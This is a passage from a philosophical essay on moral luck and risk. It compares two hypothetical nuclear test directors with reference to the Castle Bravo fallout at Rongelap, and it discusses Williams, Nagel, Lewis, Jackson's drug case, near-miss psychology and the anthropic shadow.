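The philosopher Norvin Richards and several others argue that a result is evidence about a person's state of mind. We rarely know how determined a would-be murderer was, and success suggests that he was in earnest. Similarly, a disaster is evidence that a risk-taker was careless. Suppose that one test director in ten is careless and runs tests with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, while the rest run tests with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Someone who hears only that a test ended in disaster should raise the probability that its director was careless from 10% to about 53%. Someone who hears only that a test went safely should lower it to about 9%. It is therefore reasonable to think worse of Archer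 than of Boyd before reading their files. The files show that they took the same care, so after reading them we have no further use for the death toll as evidence.

The result is weak evidence of carelessness even before anyone reads the files, because in this example almost half the disasters happen to careful directors. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), made a similar complaint about punishing successful attempts more severely because success suggests determination. He thought it unjust to treat one unreliable part of the evidence as conclusive. He pointed out that nobody would think it fair to give older criminals longer sentences, even if they turned out to be more determined on average.

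This explanation does not cover the bereaved relative who has read both files, accepts that the directors took equal care, and still blames Archer more. Zimmerman's distinction between the scope and the degree of responsibility is meant for people like her. On his account, she sees that Archer is responsible for more and wrongly infers that he is more to blame. In his handbook chapter *Moral Luck*, Andrew Khoury quotes Zimmerman's slogan that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". The relative could accept the distinction and reply that causing more deaths is one thing that makes a person more blameworthy.

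Two recent arguments try to rule out that reply. Matthew Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. On his argument, the size of a person's causal contribution therefore does not affect the degree of blame. Nor does the outcome, since it could matter only through the person's part in causing it. Designers, forecasters and commanders all contributed to the exposure at Rongelap, and if Talbert is right, nobody has to apportion their contributions to judge Graves. A defender of moral luck might answer that blame depends on whether someone caused the harm at all, not on how much of it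 he caused.

When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, whether she chose rationally depends on the odds, not on whether the shot goes in. David Enoch argues that moral evaluation can also ignore results, and that we have reason to want it to, because how well someone acted in her circumstances predicts her future conduct better than one result does. A laboratory deciding whether Archer should run the next test would be foolish to consider only the death toll. Williams would have disputed the premise that results can't affect whether a choice was rational. He thought that success could give a painter modelled on Gauguin, who deserted his family for his art, a rational justification that he lacked when he left.

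If the deaths do not count, Adam Smith's view implies that the directors should be judged by their intentions, though he admitted that hardly anyone's feelings follow this rule in particular cases. Khoury has defended a similar view, on which people are fundamentally responsible for what they will. On this view, Archer and Boyd can be blamed only for their decisions to fire, which they made with the same papers on the desk. What happened afterwards, including the wind, does not affect their blame. The usual objection is that luck also affects what people will. The philosopher Joel Feinberg noted that a coughing fit can interrupt a decision as easily as something can deflect a bullet.

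Khoury suggests a way to answer this objection. He imagines a student, Ari, who thinks that two equally negligent drivers deserve equal blame, even though only one of them kills a pedestrian. Ari's reason is that both drivers have the same negligent character, and the pedestrian in the road is external to it. He does not appeal to control. Another student might say that the pedestrian is external to what the drivers willed. Either student can reject resultant luck without rejecting other kinds of moral luck, since a person's character is not external to itself, nor is the will. Robert Hartman, a recent defender of moral luck, objects that accounts based on character cannot explain why anyone cared about control in the first place. Khoury replies that this objection assumes what is in dispute.

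### The case for blaming Archer more

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy, because this best explains our feelings about harm. We resent people who cause harm more than people who try and fail, we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves, and when we face a decision we feel that its consequences will affect how good or bad our choice was. Moore's opponents explain these feelings in other ways, and his argument depends on those explanations being weaker than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites survey experiments in which people who compared a case with harm and a case without it side by side tended to blame both agents equally.

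Moore also tries to show that we never held the control principle. He thinks that when people say luck should not affect moral judgement, they mean freakish luck, a departure from the normal course of events. In this sense, a gunman who hits his target has not been lucky, even though he did not control the wind, but luck has intervened if an extraordinary gust blows his bullet aside. This supports Moore's view of murderers but creates a problem in Archer's case, because the wind that killed the settlement was itself a one-in-a-hundred event. By Moore's own test Archer might have an excuse, unless he loses it because he foresaw that the wind could turn.

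Michael Otsuka's account fits risk-takers better. He holds that a person is blameworthy only if he had enough control to avoid all blame. If he did, how much blame he deserves can depend on how the gamble turned out. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road is unlucky and does not deserve blame. A reckless driver could have declined the risk, so if he kills the dog he deserves more blame than a reckless driver who gets home without hitting anything. In support, Otsuka argues that the dead dog's owner can reasonably be more resentful. His opponents can reply that the greater resentment is understandable but not justified.

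Hartman's argument relies less on feelings about results. In his example, three people each plan a murder and have one chance to pull the trigger. Sneezy sneezes and never fires, Off-Target fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her victim. Hartman assumes that circumstantial luck affects blame, so Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. But Off-Target and Bulls-Eye differ in much the same way, since they had identical plans and were separated only by an accident that neither controlled. He concludes by analogy that Bulls-Eye is more blameworthy than Off-Target.

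Some critics deny that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. The case for circumstantial luck is stronger when people never face the choice, as with the German who left for Argentina, but such cases are less like the difference between hitting and missing.

### People who would have done the same

One way to avoid Hartman's conclusion is to deny circumstantial luck as well as resultant luck, as Zimmerman does. He compares George, who shoots Henry, with Georg, who would freely have shot Henrik if he had not been too timid, or too deaf to hear Henrik's insults. Georg has killed nobody and planned nothing, so the scope of his responsibility is zero. But Zimmerman holds him responsible to the same degree as George, because of what he would have done.

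If this is right, many people who had no part in nuclear testing would deserve blame in an accurate history of it. A physicist who spent the war on radar might be as blameworthy as Archer, if he would have fired the device in Archer's place. Khoury argues that this view makes everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy, because for nearly any possible act, good or bad, there are some circumstances in which each of us would freely have done it. Blame would then no longer distinguish one person from another. Critics also doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done in a situation that never arose.

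Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who grows up in a peaceful, isolated utopia. Because life there has never tested her, she lacks the traits that would help her resist tyranny, and she would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. Hanna thinks she is plainly less culpable than an actual collaborator. If so, some luck affects blame, and those who deny that luck in outcomes (resultant luck) does too need a reason to treat it differently.

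Lewis gave a reason to treat luck in circumstances differently from luck in outcomes. When two people share a weakness and only one meets temptation, they end up different in how they are and how they act. Hitting or missing makes no such difference, because the shooter has already finished acting. Archer and Boyd both decided to endanger a settlement, and the radar physicist never decided to do so. Judging the men by their choices therefore allows someone to blame Archer more than the physicist but no more than Boyd. This means giving up the control principle in its unqualified form, since the physicist did not control whether he had to choose. That seems worth accepting, given that the alternatives are to blame nearly everyone for nearly everything or to blame a man more because of which way the wind blew.

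### The lorry driver and the nameless virtue

Equal blame does not mean the two directors should feel the same way. Williams's example was a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We try to console him, but Williams thought our sympathy presupposes "something special about his relation to this happening" that his innocence does not remove. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret, and philosophers disagree about how close it comes to guilt. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, reads Williams as expecting the driver to feel something like self-reproach, and calls this peculiar because the driver caused the death but is not morally responsible for it. Nagel saw no ground for self-reproach, so he did not count the driver's case as moral luck.

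Susan Wolf uses the example to explain why people seem to blame the unlucky more. She describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for what one's actions bring about, even when one is not responsible for it. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. We would think badly of a lorry driver who shrugged and drove on, and we expect more anguish from a negligent driver who has killed someone than from an equally negligent one who has not. Wolf believes we easily mistake this reasonable expectation for a judgement that the driver who killed is more blameworthy.

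Moore objects that if people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. Another critic, Darren Domsky, says that we not only hope the unlucky will blame themselves but also judge them more blameworthy. Domsky may be right about what people do, but Moore's conclusion does not seem to follow. The careful lorry driver ought to feel something that a bystander need not, yet almost nobody thinks he is to blame. The fitting amount of anguish can therefore rise with the harm even when there is no blame. Likewise, more anguish could be fitting for Archer than for Boyd even if they are equally to blame. Archer might go to the survivors, tell them everything he knew and back their claims against the government, and those who knew him would rightly think less of him if he did not.

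### Punishment as a lottery

Even people who think that Archer and Boyd are equally blameworthy may want to punish only Archer. Lewis looked for a way to defend this. In his example, two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum, shoot at their enemies with equal malice and care. Dee hits and Dum misses. Dee is punished far more harshly, although they were equally wicked and dangerous. Deterrence does not explain the difference, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a separate choice about whether to succeed.

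Lewis's proposal is that the law already punishes both men alike, by making both take the same risk. He reached it in steps:

1. Imagine that a court sentences every attempted murderer to draw straws, with death for the losers. If he exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones.
2. An official could draw the straws before the trial, and could announce the result.
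3. The winners could serve a short prison term, so that people still take the trial seriously.
4. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime with a stand-in victim, which would match the original risk without anyone having to measure it.
5. The cheapest and most exact re-enactment is the crime itself. If the victim dies, the criminal loses his lottery.

The last step describes the existing practice. Dee and Dum deserve the same lottery, and Dee lost. Lewis imagined an argument about whether this is just. One person says that equal chances are equal treatment, since we accept lotteries for sharing out burdens that we cannot divide. The other replies that the winners and losers are equally guilty but do not suffer equally. Lewis thought that the defender of the lottery was winning the argument, but he concluded that the practice was most likely unjust, although he did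 not understand why.

Applied to test directors who took an unjustified risk, the lottery would give Archer and Boyd the same one-in-a-hundred chance of a severe penalty, equal to the chance of death they imposed on each settler. The wind would determine the result. But Lewis's defence works only if someone also discovers the risk Boyd took, convicts him and gives him the lesser sentence that lottery winners serve. Near misses rarely lead to convictions. When only people whose gambles fail come before a court or inquiry, the lottery no longer expresses the same condemnation of everyone who took the risk.

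### Exposure as the wrong

In a footnote, Lewis observed that Dee violated two of his victim's rights, the right not to be harmed and the right not to be endangered, while Dum violated only the second. If people have a right not to be endangered, Boyd may have wronged a hundred people by risking their lives without asking them, even though nothing happened to them. They could reasonably object if they found out ten years later, just as a householder could object to a stranger who had let himself in, looked around and left everything in place. On this account, if the planners' decision not to evacuate Rongelap was wrong, it was wrong before the device went off, and it would have been wrong even if the wind had carried the fallout elsewhere.

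A right against being put at risk cannot forbid all risk, because everyone endangers other people, if only by driving to the shops. It can forbid only risks that are too large, too pointless, or imposed on people who neither agreed to them nor share in the benefit. Drivers are also pedestrians on other days and gain from the rules that let people drive, whereas Archer's settlers had no comparable bargain with him. Even with these conditions, the right does not settle whether a risk's purpose justifies it, so someone still has to weigh the two.

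It is also unclear which probability measures the danger. Lewis listed four candidates: the objective chance, the estimate of an observer with the best feasible instruments, the estimate that would be reasonable given what the agent knew, and the agent's actual belief. These can differ widely. At the midnight briefing before Bravo, the commanders believed that no fallout should reach Rongelap. A reasonable person who had also heard Plank's warning might have put the chance much higher, and an observer who could see how the cloud would spread would have thought fallout there almost certain. If the weather is deterministic, the objective chance of disaster was 100% at Archer's site and zero at Boyd's, so on that measure Boyd endangered nobody. To treat the two directors alike, the account must use what they knew or could reasonably have believed.

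Finally, exposure cannot be the whole of the wrong, because the families of Archer's dead have a far graver complaint than Boyd's settlers, who are all alive. Lewis's pair of rights allows for this, since Archer violated both, but it also means that the wind helps determine how many rights he violated. That is compatible with equal blame if, as Zimmerman argues, Archer is answerable for more wrongs without being a worse man. The account also gives each settler the same complaint whether the risk falls on all hundred together or on each separately. Many people would think it worse to risk wiping out a whole community at once, and that judgement must rest on something other than individual rights.

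### Verdicts on the two directors

The table assumes that the one-in-a-hundred risk was unjustified. It includes the colleague who would have fired the device if the laboratory had sent them to a test site.

| Position | Archer compared with Boyd | The colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Blame attaches to the will (Khoury) | Equally blameworthy | Not to blame for a decision he never made |
| Blame attaches to character | Equally blameworthy if their characters are alike | As blameworthy as someone with the same character who fired |
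| No luck of any kind affects blame (Zimmerman) | Equally blameworthy, but Archer is responsible for more | As blameworthy as both, though responsible for nothing |
| Luck affects blame (Moore, Hartman) | Archer is more blameworthy | Less blameworthy than either |
| The nameless virtue (Wolf) | Equally blameworthy, but Archer should take more upon himself | Has no deaths to answer for |
| The penal lottery (Lewis) | Both deserve the same risk of punishment, and Archer lost | Faces no lottery |
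| Exposure is a wrong in itself | Both wronged their settlements, and Archer also killed people | Wronged nobody |

If the risk was justified and the directors took every precaution it called for, most of these differences disappear. Otsuka's condition for blame is not met, no one has committed an offence that could be punished by lottery, and Archer is in the same position as the lorry driver. Most therefore depends on whether the test was worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a settlement, which the directors had to judge before either of them knew what the wind would do. On all of these views, an unjustified gamble at Boyd's site remains unjustified even though the wind held.

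## Can success justify a gamble with other people's lives?

Boyd might defend his test in two ways. He might say the gamble was a good choice because it ended well, since the country has its weapon and the settlement is unharmed. Or he might say the harmless result shows the danger was always small. Someone could accept either defence and reject the other, because whether success justifies a choice is a separate question from whether it is evidence that the risk was low.

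### Gauguin and the trustee

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that success can justify a choice afterwards. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live and paint in Tahiti. The painter cares about what he is doing to them but believes that this life will make him a real painter, and he cannot know whether he is right. Williams held that only success could justify the choice. If the painter fails, he did wrong and has nothing to set against the harm to his family. The philosopher Gerald Lang (2018) points out in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams's claim was subtler than this, because he held that success gives the painter a basis for thinking he was justified, not that it justifies him.

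Williams did not believe that a rule could justify the choice in advance. A rule that great artists may leave their families is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is great. A rule for people who are convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. A rule for people who are *reasonably* convinced of it assumes that there is a reasonable way to form that conviction, and Williams asked whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

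Boyd's position is different because he could consult forecasters, and he did. Weather records show how often a given wind occurs, but there are no comparable records for one man's undeveloped talent. A rule that a director may fire if he reasonably believes the risk is small enough for the purpose may be hard to apply, but it isn't absurd.

Williams also thought that only some kinds of failure count against the painter. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, the sacrifice was for nothing, but he will never learn whether he was wrong to make it. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to have no great gift, he was wrong. Williams called the injury bad luck *extrinsic* to the project, which leaves the choice without a justification. He called the missing gift bad luck *intrinsic* to it, which shows that the choice was unjustified. Intrinsic luck can also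 involve other people. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the relationship fails because too much depends on it. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without failing in this way.

In a weapons test, this distinction does little to help the people at risk. The project is to find out whether a device works, so the wind is extrinsic to it. The Bravo device worked, with far more power than its designers expected. If success in the project were enough to justify the gamble, Bravo's makers would be justified whatever happened at Rongelap.

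Williams's argument does not support that conclusion, because he limited it in ways that exclude most test directors. It concerned decisions that shape the rest of a person's life, so that the person later judges the decision from within the life it produced. Williams agreed that when a decision is one of a continuing series, people reasonably care more about how well they deliberated than about how one case turned out. An official who approves one test after another makes decisions of this kind.

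Williams also conceded that the people whom the painter wronged may still complain. Even if he succeeds, he has no right to expect his family to accept his justification. Williams thought the same of politics, where the public can have reason to approve of a choice that cheated or injured particular people. He thought those people are right to complain, and that it is patronising to tell them they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. They can decide for themselves how far to adopt the point of view from which the justification counts. If Boyd's test brought the country some great benefit, the settlers would not have to be glad that he took the risk, even if his countrymen were.

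Williams mentioned in passing a case closer to Boyd's. A trustee for children may not gamble with their money, even if they would get all the winnings and he would be free to take the same risk with his own. Winning does not remove the objection at all. The planners who chose not to evacuate Rongelap were more like this trustee than like the painter, because they were responsible for other people's safety.

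Lang examines what could justify the painter, and his doubts apply to successful officials too. The value of the paintings alone cannot justify him, because then it would not matter whether an injury or a lack of talent prevented them, and Anna's success would have given the world nothing comparable. Success may leave the painter without regret, all things considered, but Lang objects that a lack of regret may be a poor guide to whether a decision was justified, since the fault may lie in the person who feels none. On the reading Lang finds most faithful to Williams, success changes the painter's outlook, and the choice makes sense from the new one. Lang replies that an outlook can change for the worse, and that a defender of ordinary morality can say the painter has left morality behind. A director whose career grew out of one lucky test will also judge that test from a life it made possible,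 which is a reason to distrust his verdict.

### Revolutionaries and statesmen

Nagel doubted that Gauguin's feelings about his success had to be moral ones, but he thought that the outcome decides some judgments that are clearly moral. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. Nagel wrote that they would be heroes if they had established a constitutional regime, but because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their troops suffered. He thought that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody failure and harsher repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots.

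These cases illustrate his view that one verdict on a decision has to wait for its outcome. Someone who starts a violent revolution knows that he will be responsible for much pointless suffering if he fails, and that the outcome will justify him if he succeeds.

Nagel thought, however, that some acts are so wrong in themselves, or so dangerous, that even a good outcome could not justify them. He did not explain how to tell which risks are too great, and Boyd's defence depends on that question. A critic of Boyd can accept everything Nagel wrote about revolutionaries and still argue that the test was one of those acts.

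Nagel's third political example shows that part of a moral verdict can hold whatever the outcome. In 1938 the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Nagel argued, Chamberlain's act would not have been the great moral disaster that made his name notorious, but it would still have betrayed the Czechs. The betrayal was complete when he signed. Likewise, if it was wrong to tell the settlers nothing, that wrong was complete before either device went off.

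### The doctor and the three drugs

The strongest case against justification by success comes from an example that the philosopher Frank Jackson made famous. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. She knows that one drug will relieve it without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she has no way to tell which is which. Call these two drugs red and blue. Holly Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, sets out the case with numbers from Michael Zimmerman:

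| Treatment | Value if red is the cure | Value if blue is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red drug | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Blue drug | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| Safe drug | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities (50% each). Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the other drugs, red or blue, would do more for John. She also knows that red has a 50% chance of being the best treatment, while the safe drug has none. So she should neither aim at the best result nor choose the option most likely to produce it.

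Suppose Jill prescribes red and John is cured. If success justified the choice, she would have been right to take an even chance of killing him for a result worth 10 points more than the safe drug's. With these values, red has a higher expected value than the safe drug only if 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 40, where *p* is the probability that red is the cure, so *p* must be above 14/15, or about 93%.

The numbers are illustrative, and they greatly understate how bad it is to kill a patient. If red were 99% likely to be the cure, its expected value would be 48.5, and Jill should apparently take a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing John to clear up a rash that she could mostly clear up with no risk. Anyone who rejects this must rate his death below −950 on the same scale, or deny that expected value is always the right guide. Elinor Mason (2013) allows for the second response in *Objectivism and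 Prospectivism About Rightness*, suggesting that it may sometimes be more appropriate to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The risks of a test fall disproportionately on the settlement near the site.

Jill's case supports what Mason calls *prospectivism*, the view that the right act is the one that is best in prospect, given what the agent is unavoidably uncertain about. *Objectivism* holds that the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Mason imagines driving home in the middle of the night and wanting to speed through a junction where she might fail to see another car. Suppose that, unknown to her, no car is coming. For an objectivist who looks only at results, speeding through may then have been right. On a prospectivist view that counts the danger heavily enough,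 it was wrong even though nobody was there.

Jackson's example does not refute objectivism on its own. As Mason notes, the philosopher Fred Feldman describes a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to give the drug that would in fact be best. Peter Graham, another objectivist, agrees that a conscientious doctor would prescribe the safe drug. He reasons that killing John would be a far graver wrong than curing him only partly, and that a conscientious person accepts the lesser wrong to avoid risking the greater. When we say that Jill ought to give the safe drug, he argues, we are using an "ought" that applies to anyone pursuing a goal under uncertainty, even the devil choosing between a plague and an earthquake.

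Smith objects that even if Jill had no wish to act morally and did not care whether John lived, she morally ought to give him the safe drug, so the "ought" cannot come from her goals. Graham later replaced Jill's actual goals with the goals she ideally ought to have. Smith answers that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, and that the one we have in mind when we judge Jill is moral.

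Her solution is to judge acts on two levels. An act is *objectively* right or wrong according to the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. It is *subjectively* right or wrong according to the best guide the agent can use when uncertain. Whether she deserves blame depends partly on whether she believed her act was subjectively wrong. If the red drug cures John, prescribing it was objectively right but subjectively wrong. Jill can regret not having known which drug was the cure, but she has no reason to regret prescribing the safe one.

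Boyd's defence confuses the two levels. Even if his test turned out for the best and firing was objectively right, he can still be accused of gambling with a hundred people's lives. That complaint concerns what he did with the information he had. Objectivism also has odd implications for precautions. If evacuating the settlement would have taken a week and some money, then failing to evacuate was right at Boyd's site and wrong at Archer's, and nobody could have followed that advice. The objective verdict is still useful to an engineer who wants to learn what would have worked and improve the next test. Mason makes a similar point about Jill, who might later learn that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure.

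If we judge a gamble by the evidence, we still have to decide whose reading of the evidence counts. Mason prefers the beliefs, probabilities and values that a reasonable agent would have had in the circumstances, since a person's actual beliefs might be crazy and perfect rationality is too demanding a standard. This is close to the ex ante judgement of Archer, which counts what he would have learned from a reasonable inquiry. An agent cannot always use this standard to decide what to do. Mason discusses a case of Smith's in which a doctor knows only the worst that each treatment could do, which is to leave the patient without the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand, and has no probabilities. The forecasters for Castle Bravo were in a similar position over fallout from the top of the cloud, because they could imagine a bad outcome but had no figure for how likely it was.

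### What a harmless test proves

Even if success does not justify a risk, it may be evidence that the risk was small. Suppose an engineer has two theories about a new device and, with no reason to prefer either, gives each a credence (degree of belief) of 50%. Each test carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster if the first theory is true, and a 10% risk if the second is.

Bayes's theorem gives the effect of a test on these credences. Multiply the credence in each theory by the probability that the theory gave to what happened, then scale the two results so that they add up to 100%. After one harmless test, the credence in the one-in-a-million theory is

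(0.5 × 0.999999) / (0.5 × 0.999999 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

One harmless test raises the engineer's credence in the safe theory only from 50% to about 53%, because that result was likely on either theory. Twenty harmless tests in a row raise it to about 89%, and it takes 44 to reach 99%. A single disaster is a hundred thousand times more probable on the dangerous theory than on the safe one, so it would raise the engineer's credence that the risk is 10% from 50% to about 99.999%.

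A clean record is even weaker evidence about smaller dangers. Suppose the risk is one in a thousand under the rival theory. Twenty harmless tests would then raise the engineer's credence in the one-in-a-million theory from 50% to 50.5%. Few weapons programmes, or other programmes with a new and dangerous technology, run enough similar trials to tell these two risks apart by counting accidents.

It can therefore be rational to change a safety programme completely after one accident, even if years of safe operation had persuaded nobody to change it. A reviewer may now believe that the device was dangerous without showing hindsight bias, but her 99.999% confidence depends on the disaster, which the engineer had not seen. If the earlier evidence really was evenly balanced, he should still be judged on a 50% probability that the device was dangerous.

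That figure does not excuse him. If an engineer finds two theories equally likely, and one puts the risk of disaster at one in a million and the other at 10%, he should average them and put the risk at about 5%. If he told the settlers that their risk was one in a million, he misled them, whatever happened next. Even after twenty harmless tests, he should put the risk of the next one at about 1%, which is still some ten thousand times higher than one in a million.

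The same arithmetic applies when an engineer trusts his theory almost completely. If he is 99% sure that the risk is one in a million, but allows a 1% chance that he has made a mistake and the risk is really 10%, the overall risk is about one in a thousand. Almost all of the danger comes from the possible mistake, as it probably did with the Trinity ignition estimate. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, write that small errors in calibrating a model can turn a probability of one in a million into one in fifty, and give the risks taken in the Fukushima nuclear project as an example.

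Someone who gains when things go well, loses little when they go badly, and is reviewed only on past performance has an incentive to prefer risks of rare but severe accidents, because these risks usually leave a clean record until disaster comes. A test director who has gone ten years without an accident may have been careful, or he may have been taking a risk that had not yet caused one, and it is hard to tell which from his record alone.

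Their remedy is that anyone who may harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They cite Hammurabi's code, which put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. They regard this exposure as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and concede that overconfident executives can take bigger risks when their own money is at stake. Exposure also falls short for the worst technological risks. The Trinity physicists had a strong reason to check their calculation that the atmosphere would not burn, since they would have died with everyone else, but nobody else had a say in the matter.

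The engineer's example assumes that the risk in each test is independent of the others, as is roughly true of wind. The danger at Trinity was different, because whether a bomb of that size can ignite the air depends on the laws of physics, which do not change between tests. If they allowed it, the first such bomb would presumably have done it. That it did not was therefore very strong evidence that a bomb like Trinity's could not ignite the atmosphere, though weaker evidence about much larger bombs. But the result does not show that the physicists were justified in being that confident the day before.

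### Learning the wrong lesson from a near miss

People often find a harmless outcome more reassuring than the odds justify. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people rated the manager of an unmanned space mission about as highly when the spacecraft had survived a fault only through luck as when nothing had gone wrong.

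In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or stop and protect it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on. Both groups had the same information about the probability of damage, so the earlier escapes were no reason to think the next storm safer. Dillon and Tinsley attributed the difference to the situation feeling less dangerous to people who knew about those escapes.

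With Matthew Cronin they later found that the effect depends on how people interpret an escape. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) used decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after an earlier escape if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Most of the decisions were about imagined situations, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the mistake than of its size among people with real responsibility.

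A visible close call is evidence of danger, and it is a mistake to treat it as a success. Suppose that for every disaster there are three close calls, in which the fallout passes just beside the settlement. The probability of a close call at each test is then three in a million on the engineer's safe theory and 30% on his dangerous theory. A close call is therefore a hundred thousand times more probable on the dangerous theory, the same ratio as for a disaster, so it should alarm him as much as a hundred deaths would. An uneventful test like Boyd's is mildly reassuring, but if nobody measures where the fallout went, he cannot tell an uneventful test from a close call.

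Searchers never found most of the debris from the Mike test. The planners of Castle Bravo supposed that it had stayed in the stratosphere, but it might have come down in places the searchers missed, and Mike would have seemed harmless either way. The missing fallout was only one of their reasons for not evacuating anyone before Bravo, so we cannot say how much Mike's apparent harmlessness contributed. But an evacuation would have protected the islanders if the planners had misread the Mike result.

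### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record is biased because nobody would be left to observe a catastrophe that wiped out all observers. It claims that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. The paper considers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. If its argument is right, humanity's survival so far is much less reassuring than it looks.

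Ćirković and colleagues use invented probabilities in their main example. In each period, a planet has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, 450 have one that kills everybody, and 50 have one that somebody survives. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or about 9%, have an eruption in their records. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival falls towards zero, survivors' records show fewer eruptions, whatever the true rate. They concluded that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

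In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the survivors should not correct their estimate of how often eruptions happen. He accepts that survivors will tend to have seen few eruptions. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel.

A short record shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose that a planet has survived eleven periods with one eruption, and compare a true eruption rate of 1/11 per period with a rate of 1/2. The probability of surviving eleven periods is about 39% at the lower rate and about 0.14% at the higher, which favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, the probability of exactly one eruption is about 10% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher, which favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Overall, the evidence favours the lower rate by about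 72 to 1. One head in eleven tosses would favour a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio. Thomas thinks that earlier writers concentrated on the effect that favours the higher rate and neglected the evidence from survival itself.

He illustrates this with a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, and whose dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. If the dog never barks, that suggests there were few heads. But once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. Similarly, once the survivors have counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal gives them no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

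Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow differs from the sampling problem it resembles. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes should not conclude from the catch that the pond has no small fish. But the holes matter only because the fisher would have had the same net whatever the pond contained. Humanity's history does depend on the rate of fatal eruptions, since a high rate would probably have ended it. Thomas adds that an observer on Mars who could read Earth's geological record, and whose existence did not depend on it, should reach the same estimate of the rate as someone on Earth.

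Thomas extends the criticism to related work. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that if observers need billions of years to evolve, the Earth's long survival cannot rule out a universe in which a typical neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years. Thomas replies that a long history is good evidence of a low rate of sterilisation, even for people who could not have observed a short history. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural risk of extinction from the 200,000 years that humans have existed. They found that this record supports a risk of one in a hundred million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000 a year. They worried that the estimate might be biased, because a species may take a long time to become able to study its own past. Thomas argues that this does not change their estimate, because the probability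 that a surviving species has reached that stage by now does not depend on the rate of extinction.

Thomas's argument assumes that once people know who they are, they should match their credences to the known chances, without asking what they ought to have believed if they had not known which observer in the world they were. Some philosophers think that this imagined ignorance matters, and that it can change the probability of events that affect how many people exist. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on it.

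The ignition case gives a simple reason to side with Thomas. Suppose the laws of physics made it either certain or impossible that a bomb like Trinity's would burn the atmosphere. Anyone alive after the test can deduce that it was impossible, and the deduction is valid even though nobody would have survived to make the opposite one. When the danger is a matter of chance, the dispute makes little difference after one escape. Suppose a single test carried either a one-in-a-million or a 10% risk of killing everyone on Earth, and the two were equally credible beforehand. After the test, Thomas's reasoning would raise the credence in the smaller risk to 53%, while the opposing view would leave it at 50%.

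## How does knowing the outcome change people's judgement of a decision?

The juror, the auditor and the bereaved relative all thought worse of Archer than of Boyd, but the juror misjudged the odds, the auditor rated the decision lower and the relative blamed Archer himself. Psychologists have run experiments on all three reactions, usually by giving people short stories that differ only in the ending and comparing their answers. In most of these experiments, the ending changes the answers. The results are less consistent on how much it changes them, and on whether people stand by the difference once they notice it.

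### How likely was it?

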